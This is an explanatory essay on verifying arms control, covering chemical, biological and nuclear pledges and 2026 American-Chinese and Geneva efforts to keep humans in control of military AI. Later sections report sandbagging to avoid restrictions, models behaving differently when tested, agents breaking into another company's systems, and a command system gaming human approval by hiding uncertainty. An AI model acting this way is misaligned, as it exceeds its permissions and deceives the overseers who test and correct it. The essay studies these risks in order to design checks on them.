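The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. A list of forbidden germs would have missed new ones, and a ban on all work with dangerous germs would have stopped a lot of medical research.

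The drawback of limiting conduct is that an observer has to judge what the work is for. Growing bacteria produces no signal that can be detected outside the building, and as Vaynman and Volpe note, some of the lethal agents are microscopic. Quantity helps a little, since vaccine research doesn't require tonnes of anthrax. But a plant that can make vaccines in bulk may be able to switch to weapons within weeks, so a state doesn't have to keep a large stockpile. There are no inspectors, so a country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

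The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors but expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make civilian medicines and did make some. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American researchers then mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

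Even after a mass poisoning, about as strong a sign of a secret germ programme as there could be, the matter took 13 years to settle. The Soviet Union may also have expected to gain more from biological weapons than the United States would have. President Nixon had given them up in 1969, before there was a treaty, largely because his advisers thought they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

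Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The technology made their work hard, but Daley also blames disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar test of purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. But this treaty also requires countries to declare what they make, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check the declarations.

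Companies use thiodiglycol in ink, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A factory that makes more than one tonne a year must declare it, and one that makes more than ten tonnes must accept inspections. Suppose a factory reports making 50 tonnes and selling 45 to ink makers, but only 2 tonnes are left in its tanks. An inspector can ask where the other 3 tonnes went without knowing what the manager intended. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use.

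Declarations and inspections have worked well against large stockpiles. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed that the last of it was destroyed in July 2023. The system is much weaker against small quantities and common chemicals. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a Syrian town in March 2017. The treaty leaves chlorine off the lists of chemicals that countries must account for because waterworks and factories everywhere use it. Dropping it in a bomb is still illegal because the treaty also judges chemicals by their purpose, but inspectors could not have prevented this by checking records.

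Any member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a similar demand in return.

### Promises that leave little trace

In June 1982 Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. NATO declined to make the same promise because it relied on the threat of using them first to deter an invasion by larger Soviet armies. A Soviet breach would have been obvious, but only once the weapons had been used, which was too late for a warning to help. Before a war, the missiles and crews that a state needs to retaliate look the same as those it needs to strike first. A leader could also have reversed the policy with a single order.

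After German reunification, officials in Bonn found records in the East German army's files of Warsaw Pact exercises in which the Pact's forces used nuclear weapons first. Some of these exercises took place after the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to do so. The records badly damaged the pledge's reputation. They don't quite prove that it was a lie, because an exercise is not an order and there is other evidence that Soviet commanders by then hoped to keep a war in Europe conventional. But they show that the pledge had not changed what officers practised.

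Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993, after it had become harder to keep. The pledge had restricted Moscow little while its tanks outnumbered NATO's, but by 1993 the Russian army was much weaker and Russia had started to depend on nuclear weapons in the way NATO once did.

China has also promised, since 1964, not to use nuclear weapons first, and for a long time the way it stored its warheads made that promise more credible. It kept most of them away from its missiles, so it would have needed time to prepare a first strike, and a rival might have noticed the convoys moving them. A missile that stands ready in a silo with its warhead attached removes that delay and the chance of warning.

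In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. American crews aimed their land-based Minuteman missiles at the open ocean instead. Neither side could check what the other had done, because a missile's target is a set of numbers in its computer. In 1997 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, and two colleagues pointed out that crews could reload the old targets within seconds. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a delay of seconds would make no difference to an attacker.

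Detargeting reduced one danger, because an American missile launched by accident would now fall into the sea. But according to Blair and his colleagues, a Russian missile launched without a target would automatically revert to its wartime target. The agreement was a friendly and perhaps useful gesture, but it did not restrain anyone who wanted to attack.

### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. They did not ban spying. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers had stolen personnel records on more than 21 million people from a government agency. American officials blamed China, but the understanding would have permitted that theft, since its apparent purpose was intelligence.

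Investigators can often work out which group was responsible for a hack from the traces it left, though sometimes only months later. The traces don't show what happens to the stolen files. A Chinese agency that copies the plans of a jet engine may use them to learn how the engine performs in combat, pass them to a manufacturer, or do both.

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it thought were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It saw them break into more than 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. This is one of the few measurements of how a limit on conduct performed, but it doesn't show that the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi caused the fall. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. By then the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed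 forces and cracking down on corruption. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it saw, and it thought some of the groups had become more careful.

Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks after the agreement. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges.

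The understanding probably reduced theft for a while, mostly because the United States had threatened sanctions just before the summit and China wanted to avoid them. Once the trade war began in 2018, China had less to lose by ignoring the understanding.

### Breaking a pledge alone

Suppose two states have each promised not to do something, and neither can see whether the other complies. The table shows one state's payoff in each case, using invented values. Its payoff is *x* if it breaks its promise while the other state keeps its own.

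| | The rival keeps the pledge | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps it | 3 | 1 |
| The state breaks it | *x* | 2 |

If *x* is 2, the state has no reason to cheat on a rival that complies, because cheating would get it 2 instead of 3. It still has to worry that the rival will cheat, as in the earlier choice between arming and disarming. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, keeping the pledge is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and breaking it is worth 2, so keeping it is better when *p* is above one half. The pledge can hold without monitoring as long as each state thinks the other will probably comply.

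If *x* is 4, the pledge fails. Cheating gets a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival complies, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival cheats. Both states therefore cheat and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3.

If *x* is just below 3, a small suspicion could make the arrangement collapse. At 2.9, for example, a state still loses slightly by cheating alone, but it should keep the pledge only if it is about 91 per cent sure that its rival will too.

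Monitoring can give a state reason to keep a pledge it would otherwise break. Suppose that a state caught cheating gets only 2, because its rival stops complying as well. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. This is less than the 3 it gets from complying when *d* is above one half. A signal that others can hear therefore matters most for limits that a state would like to break.

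For a country with hundreds of satellites, *x* is low for tests that scatter debris in space. It may be higher for North Korea, which has hardly any satellites to lose. For commercial hacking, *x* is high because a stolen design is worth just as much to the thief's companies whether or not the other side also steals. The pledge against commercial hacking therefore needed a penalty, and it weakened when the penalty became weaker.

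Making violations easy to detect is not enough to keep countries to a rule if they gain a lot by breaking it. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety. But a submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, and Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the rule in the Second World War.

The value of *x* can also change within hours. In peacetime, a nuclear first strike would ruin the country that launched it, so a promise not to strike first is easy to keep. In a crisis, a leader may decide that war is coming anyway and that striking first would destroy half the missiles aimed at his cities. He would then have a strong reason to break a promise he had meant the week before. A commander who has promised to wait for a human decision before a weapon fires could face a similar temptation if waiting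 might lose the battle.

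## Identifying what an AI agreement limits

A promise to wait for a human decision limits conduct but takes no weapon out of service. An agreement could instead limit capability, for example by banning drones that can pick their own targets. Under a limit on conduct, a state could keep those drones as long as a person approved each target. The United States has also limited hardware by restricting the chips that China may buy.

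The table sorts the main commitments that bear on American and Chinese military AI.

| Commitment | What it binds | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American rules on advanced chips | Hardware, and who may rent it | American law, which China opposes |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Conduct: the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' published accounts, not legally binding |
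| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Conduct: military decisions that use AI | Described by an American official, reportedly in no written text |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Two years to produce an instrument, which may or may not be binding |

The chip rules are the only limit on hardware in the table, and they are not an agreement. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the new rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers.

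A customs officer can check the model number on a crate of chips. But a company that rents computing power in another country never receives the chips, so officials have to find out who the customer is. The part of the rule that covers renting is therefore closer to a limit on conduct. Neither part affects whether a person approves an attack, because a drone can recognise a tank with a chip far weaker than an H200.

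### Two American-Chinese statements

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government reported the same point. The two leaders also called for care in developing military AI, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance.

The statement covers one decision, which very few people can make. It does not stop either country from using AI to interpret warnings of an attack or to recommend a response. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied entirely on a computer's assessment of the threat would still be complying.

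This promise is probably easy to keep, because few leaders would want to give up that decision. A possible exception is a leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill him before he could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for that situation, but by most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader and much less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to the television channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump met Xi. He called AI "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred term. The Straits Times quotes him describing the understanding in three ways:

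- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The effect of requiring human involvement depends on which decisions the requirement covers. Suppose an army sends 500 drones to destroy supply trucks over a week. If humans must be involved in any military decision, someone has to take part in each attack on a truck. If they only have to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could approve the whole campaign on Monday and leave the drones to choose their own targets until Sunday.

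"Involved" is also vague. It could describe a person who approves each target, one who watches a screen and can call off an attack, or one who wrote the list of permitted targets the day before. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese side also reported a pledge to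 cooperate more on AI.

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since nothing in the Chinese account contradicts it. But the Shenzhen understanding has no text to prove a Chinese official wrong if he later denies that his government promised anything specific about weapons. In 1979 Carter had a written Soviet statement on the Backfire bomber and still insisted that Brezhnev confirm the production rate aloud. The Shenzhen understanding includes no comparable figure. The 2024 statement is narrower but better documented, because both governments published it.

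### What Geneva decided

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a conference in Geneva agreed on how to continue much older talks on autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have held these talks for more than ten years. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

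Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

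China's position is less clear. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, China's delegate supported further rules under the convention and a mandate that all parties could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Britain's delegate was similarly cautious, while Austria's wanted a mandate to negotiate.

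Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law already covers these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He agreed that human control was important, but said each state should decide what form it takes. A rule like that would be almost impossible to break, because each state could define control as whatever its forces already do.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have committed them to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three they had dropped both phrases after Russian objections. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but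 the conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The mandate is still a small advance. The previous one, from 2023, required experts to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). They now have to produce the instrument itself, and Anews reports that they can recommend making it a binding protocol, which any party could then refuse.

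### What the draft rules would limit

The experts working under the 2023 mandate met formally for 30 days and agreed on their elements on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, shows how the experts approached the problem.

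They defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a drone with an unassisted mode would seem to count even if its crew never uses that mode. In a rough transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker who appears to be the group's chair takes much the same view. The definition resembles SALT II's counting rule, which treated every missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. Defining the weapon by its capabilities would avoid arguments about how the crew had set the drone on a particular day, provided that others could find out which modes it has.

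The speaker also said that an officer who identifies a particular formation of vehicles and sends the weapon to attack it has chosen that group of targets himself. But if he only tells the weapon to attack a category, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to hit, the speaker still counts the weapon as autonomous.

Although the definition is about capability, most of the rules in the December draft are about conduct. Under the draft, states should limit the kinds of targets an autonomous weapon may attack, the area it may cover, how long it may operate and how many attacks it may make. They should also make sure it can't significantly change its own mission without human involvement. One paragraph is closer to a limit on hardware, because it would bar states from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. But an inspector could not apply it by weighing and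 measuring the weapon, as with a tank.

The draft leaves compliance to each state. Governments would review their own weapons, test them, train their own operators and investigate their own incidents. They could exchange information about their legal reviews if they wished.

### Autonomy as a software setting

The software on an attack drone might compare the camera's images with the kinds of target it has been trained to recognise, pick out a likely one, and then check a setting. If the setting requires approval, the drone sends a picture to an operator and waits. Otherwise, it attacks. The airframe, engine, camera, warhead and most of the software are the same in both cases.

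Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the related point that an autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, not how it looks. Public information often does not show how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

A crew could change such a setting in seconds, much as American and Russian crews could reload their missiles' targets after the 1994 detargeting agreement. An army could also send the change to thousands of drones at once. The drafters of SALT II and the ABM Treaty could rely on flight tests and large radars because a state could not take the dangerous step without them. But an army can switch off an approval requirement without building anything, and perhaps without any test that outsiders would notice, since it can practise with the requirement on.

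Armies also have a legitimate reason to build the unassisted mode, because a drone that must wait for approval is useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Both sides in Ukraine use jamming heavily, which has encouraged work on drones that can finish an attack without their operators. Guiding a drone through a long optical fibre avoids the jamming and keeps an operator in contact, but the drone can still be built to attack without the operator's approval.

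An autonomy limit is therefore much like a limit on intentions. Like a leader's plans, a drone's setting can depend on circumstances. For example, the software might require approval unless the link has been down for 30 seconds. A rival who watched a year of peacetime exercises would see the drone wait for approval every time and learn nothing about what it does when jammed.

Unlike a leader's mind, though, software could be read by others. If the approval rule is a few lines of ordinary code, an engineer with access to the right copy could check it in an afternoon. This gives autonomy limits an advantage over a promise such as no first use. But the engineer would have to know that the drones run the same copy in wartime, and could not tell from the code how carefully the operator looks at the pictures.

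Human approval can be nominal even when the software requires it. This is a particular danger with command systems, which recommend plans or targets to officers instead of attacking anything themselves. An officer who has seen the system get a hundred recommendations right may accept the next one without checking it. This is called automation bias. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the system unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

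Speed makes this worse. If one side's approvals take two minutes and the other's take two seconds, the slower side will be under pressure to cut its checks, which it can do without removing anyone from the process.

### What outsiders could learn about one system

A hypothetical military unit has 40 attack drones and one operator, who must approve every attack. Its government has promised that a human will always decide whether to attack. A rival might try to verify that promise by using satellites, sending an inspector to the base, or having someone read the system's logs after a battle.

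| Observer | Could learn | Could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | How many drones and control vehicles there are, and roughly how many attacks take place | Whether anyone approved an attack |
| Inspector | What the operator sees, how many operators there are, and which software is installed that day | What the unit will install after the visit, or how it will behave in a war |
| Log reader | Who approved each recorded attack, when, and how quickly | Whether the log is complete and honest, or whether the operator was paying attention |

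Satellites can count equipment and see burnt-out trucks, but the drones look the same whichever setting they use. Radio receivers could help a little. If a drone attacks after an hour of complete jamming, an operator probably did not approve the attack just beforehand, but may have approved the target before the drone lost contact.

An inspector could learn more by counting the operators than by checking the button on the console. If each of the 40 drones asks for a decision every two minutes, a single operator receives 20 requests a minute and has three seconds for each. He can't examine a picture properly in that time, so human control would be nominal however well the software worked. With ten operators, each would have 30 seconds per request. The government could show the inspector ten operators and send nine home the next day, but it would first have to find and train them.

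The log reader has the most direct evidence. Suppose the log shows that an operator approved 998 of 1,000 requests and refused two. If the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 5 per cent of requests, he should have refused 50. An operator who noticed four fifths of the mistakes would have refused 40, so two refusals would suggest that he was pressing the button without looking. But if the software makes only two mistakes in every 1,000 requests, a careful operator could have produced the same log, so the reader also needs to know how accurate the software is.

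A log can't show an attack that nobody recorded, so logs and satellite images are more useful together than separately. If the log lists 45 attacks but the images show 60 destroyed vehicles in places where only these drones were operating, the government has to explain the other 15.

All of this assumes that a government will let a rival into its base and hand over its records. The records would show where its drones had been and which vehicles their software fails to recognise, and an enemy could use them to hide its own trucks. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which an inspection good enough to detect cheating also reveals too much. The problem is especially bad for military software, because inspectors who read the code to check whether a drone complies may also see how to defeat it.

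### When the state complies but the system does not

The Backfire bomber needed a crew acting on orders, so if one had attacked the United States, Americans could reasonably have assumed that somebody in the Soviet chain of command wanted the attack. With an AI system, a government may give the right orders and choose the right settings but still break the agreement.

This can happen because developers don't write most of an AI model's behaviour line by line. They train it on many examples, reward it for good results, then find out what it has learned by watching what it does. A model's propensity, as distinct from its capability, is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to ignore an instruction but almost never do so, or it may often ignore instructions in a kind of situation its developers never tried.

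Developers might train a command system to get targets destroyed quickly and instruct it to obtain human approval first. The system might learn to treat approval for one vehicle as covering the whole convoy. It might also learn that officers approve more requests when it leaves out uncertainty, and so leave it out. An officer would still approve every attack, and the log would look normal. Nobody would have intended this behavior, and the developers might not find it by inspecting the model, which consists largely of billions of unlabeled numbers.

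In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not intended this. The incident shows that a leading developer can be wrong about what its own systems will do. But one incident with a civilian developer does not show how often military systems would go beyond their orders, and an army might give its systems fewer opportunities to do so.

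A rival who sees a forbidden attack then has to decide whether it was deliberate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other state secretly means to break its promise, and then learns that it has made an attack that no human approved. In a given year, a cheating state would have a 60 per cent chance of being seen making such an attack, and an honest state with very reliable systems would have a 1 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is cheating rises to about 94 per cent. If honest states' systems are less reliable, so that an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of being seen making such an attack, the probability of cheating rises only to 60 per cent.

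Violations are weaker evidence of bad intentions when AI systems are unreliable, because they may be accidents. This might stop a government from overreacting to an accident, but it also gives a cheating government an excuse. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It might help with accidents, but a government could also use it to make excuses.

A promise about AI conduct therefore depends on both the leaders' intentions and the system's propensity. Better relations between the two presidents would help with their intentions but would not improve the software. A state that wants to keep such a promise has to test its own systems, and it may have to convince its rival that the tests were good.

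### AI capability is hard to observe too

For missiles, capabilities were much easier to observe than intentions. The difference is smaller for AI because nobody can photograph what a model can do. Developers and governments have to test the model, and tests can miss capabilities.

A model's test score depends partly on the tools and supporting software around it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles for AI systems, tested the same OpenAI model with two kinds of supporting software, and the model did far better with one than the other. A state that tested a rival's model with poor tools could seriously underestimate it. Some tests have also become too easy. By May 2026, METR, an American organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, no longer considered its results reliable for the longest tasks, because too few of its tasks were hard enough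 to challenge the best models.

Models may also behave differently when being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, reported that some models could recognise tests and that this affected their behaviour. They also described a model that deliberately answered questions wrongly when a high score might have led to restrictions on it. A model may therefore do well on a safety test only because it recognised the test, or do badly on a test of ability because it wasn't trying.

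Software is also easy to copy. The Soviet Union would have struggled to hide a thousand missile silos, but a large AI model can fit on a few disks. If a treaty required a state to delete a model, inspectors could watch someone erase it and still not know whether another copy existed. Such a ban would do badly on two of the tests for choosing a unit, since inspectors could not count the copies and a state could restore the model in hours.

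Chips are a better unit in this respect, because they take a long time to make and training advanced models requires many of them. Big data centres are also visible from above. But the number of chips a state has is only a rough measure of its capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a state that has already trained a model needs far fewer to run it. Individual chips are also small enough to smuggle, and Mint reports that the US government is investigating a possible case of smuggling.

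Capability is still easier to test than propensity. If a model succeeds at a task under controlled conditions, testers know it is capable of that task. They can also give it better tools and more attempts to get closer to the limit of what it can do. To learn its propensity, they have to reproduce the circumstances in which it will have to choose, and for a military system those include a real war.

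## Deciding how far to rely on a limit on AI conduct

Nobody can stage a real war to test a rival's promise that its weapons will wait for human approval. But an official may have to decide this year whether that promise should change how many drone operators her army trains or how many air defences it buys. She can first ask whether the rival would gain from breaking the promise unilaterally, and then estimate how likely anyone is to notice. Then she has to choose whether to rely on the promise, hedge against its failure or disregard it.

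### Would breaking the pledge pay?

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that arms agreements always raise the worry that a state that cheats will have an advantage in battle over one that complies. A pledge can last without monitoring if neither side would gain by breaking it alone and each expects the other to comply. With AI, the gain from breaking a limit depends mostly on how much a side loses by waiting for a human, so the official should consider each kind of decision separately.

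A country with missiles on submarines at sea can retaliate hours or even days after an attack, so it loses little by waiting before a nuclear launch. Handing the decision to a computer would save a few minutes that the country doesn't need, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Few leaders want to give up this power anyway. The United States and China therefore both have reasons to keep their 2024 promise to leave humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if the other side broke it.

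Waiting for human approval can be disastrous when rockets are already in the air. Suppose 30 rockets will hit a base within a minute, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception, so he has time to approve only 12. According to CNAS (2015), a Washington research institute, at least thirty countries already had defences that could fire on their own at incoming rockets and missiles, because such attacks can be too fast and too large for human operators. A person supervises these systems and can shut them down, by hand if necessary. If a pledge required human approval for every shot, these countries would have to break it or let rockets through, and most would surely break it.

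Attacks on moving vehicles are a harder case. A drone that waits for approval may lose a truck in a forest, and a commander who is losing a battle will be tempted to let it strike without approval. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the law does, and that these weapons are a step towards less brutal wars. A commander who believed this could break the pledge without feeling guilty.

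| Decision | Cost of waiting for a human | Would a pledge hold without monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large operation | Almost none, since planning takes days or weeks | Almost certainly |
| Launch nuclear weapons | Small, if some weapons would survive an attack | Probably |
| Attack a bridge | Small, since the bridge will still be there | Probably |
| Attack vehicles while the enemy jams radio links | Often the loss of the target | Probably not in a hard war |
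| Intercept rockets | Casualties within a minute | No |

On its narrowest reading, the Shenzhen understanding covers only the first row. That version would be very easy to keep, but it would hardly restrict anyone. On its broadest reading, the understanding includes the last two rows and would probably fail in a war. The Straits Times reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the understanding has nothing to do with American-Chinese competition. His view is plausible for the decision to start a major operation, but much less so for fast engagements, where the main reason to leave the human out is to beat the other side.

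The official should also subtract what the rival would lose through its own systems' mistakes. That loss is hard to estimate. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

### What a clean year would show

Suppose the official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival is complying. If it is, the monitoring system has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any year. A year passes with no alarm.

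If the system would have caught a violator only 20 per cent of the time, then 80 per cent of violators would also have had a clean year. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is complying is now

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

If the system would have caught 90 per cent of violators, the 0.8 becomes 0.1 and the answer is about 0.93. The table also shows what the official should think if there is an alarm.

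| Chance of catching a violator | Confidence after a clean year | Confidence after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 64% | 27% |
| 50% | 74% | 13% |
| 90% | 93% | 8% |

In the first row, the system raises an alarm as often for honest states as for violators, so its reports don't help distinguish them. In the second row, a year without an alarm is very weak evidence of compliance, but an alarm should worry the official a good deal.

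Five clean years in a row with the 20 per cent system would raise her confidence to 78 per cent if the years were independent, but they probably aren't. If monitors missed a violation this year because they could not see into the rival's software, they will probably miss it next year for the same reason.

Even perfect peacetime monitoring would not catch a rival that plans to stop requiring approval only when war begins. The official's confidence about what the rival would do in a war should therefore stay at 60 per cent.

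### What the verification studies cover

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know. To check compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used a detector to tell missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that any trained expert can validate such a measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, but experts can't yet use these methods to settle disagreements.

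Researchers are more hopeful about checking how states use large numbers of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that a state could train a large model across many small data centres and that armies would use AI for secret work. It still concludes that states, which can't verify rules on computing in data centres today, could do so after five years of serious effort. This might require special monitoring hardware in the data centres, and another data centre that both sides trust to process sensitive records without revealing them. The paper rates verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

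*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification methods that states could combine. Three monitor chips. Security features inside a chip could record its work, separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

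With these methods, a monitor could check a state's account of how it has used its chips. The state declares each job, and the monitor reruns a sample on trusted computers to see whether the results match. The monitor then compares the total computing time of the declared jobs with how long the sensors suggest the chips were busy. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs used 6 million and the sensors suggest that the chips were busy for 7 million, the state has to explain the other million. The monitor also has to look for undeclared data centres.

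If the six methods worked independently and each caught a third of violations, they would together catch about 91 per cent, which is close to the last row of the table above. Two methods that each caught a tenth would together catch 19 per cent. False alarms add up in the same way, so the six methods would need false-alarm rates averaging less than one per cent to keep the total at 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested.

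These methods are for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they would suit checking a promise not to train a certain kind of model. But a drone that decides whether to attack may use one small chip for a few seconds, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. The next table compares what monitors could check with what the official wants to know.

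| What monitors check | What they could learn | How much it shows about human approval in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | Where a state keeps large numbers of chips | Almost nothing |
| Chip use | How hard the chips are working | Almost nothing |
| Declared workloads | Which models the state trained, and on what data | A little, if it trained them to wait for approval |
| Personnel | What staff and soldiers know about orders and practice | Possibly a lot |
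| Intelligence | Intercepted orders, stolen manuals, captured drones | Possibly a lot, but unpredictably |

The methods that depend on people are also the closest to being ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year, with asylum for people who report violations. An army that stopped requiring approval throughout its forces would have to tell thousands of operators, so more people could expose it than could expose a small secret laboratory. But a Chinese soldier who informed the United States would take an enormous risk, and few soldiers from any country would inform a rival during a war.

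To check how a state uses a model after training it, monitors have to know about every running copy and make sure each has the required oversight. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way is to keep the model inside a few closely monitored data centres. An army can't do this with the software in its drones, because it has to work when the enemy has cut the radio link.

States could also agree on how their models should behave, for example that a model will never carry out a military first strike. Scher and Thiergart say that current tests cannot assess a model's propensities well enough to check such a promise. They estimate that making this approach work would take between one and 100 years, and put a question mark after the 100.

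Another idea is to put a secure processor next to the drone's AI chip to verify how the drone makes its decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this possible, but points out that the drone's owner could stop the verification and break the promise at any time. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. A sudden stop in peacetime would be a useful warning, but both sides would probably stop on the first day of a war.

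Some arms control specialists instead suggest limiting things that others can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, not just autonomous ones.

### Daley's objection

Better technology will not necessarily make verification easier. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In August 2026, Daley argued that better monitoring can also reveal more secrets, which worsens the old conflict between checking a treaty and protecting a country's defences.

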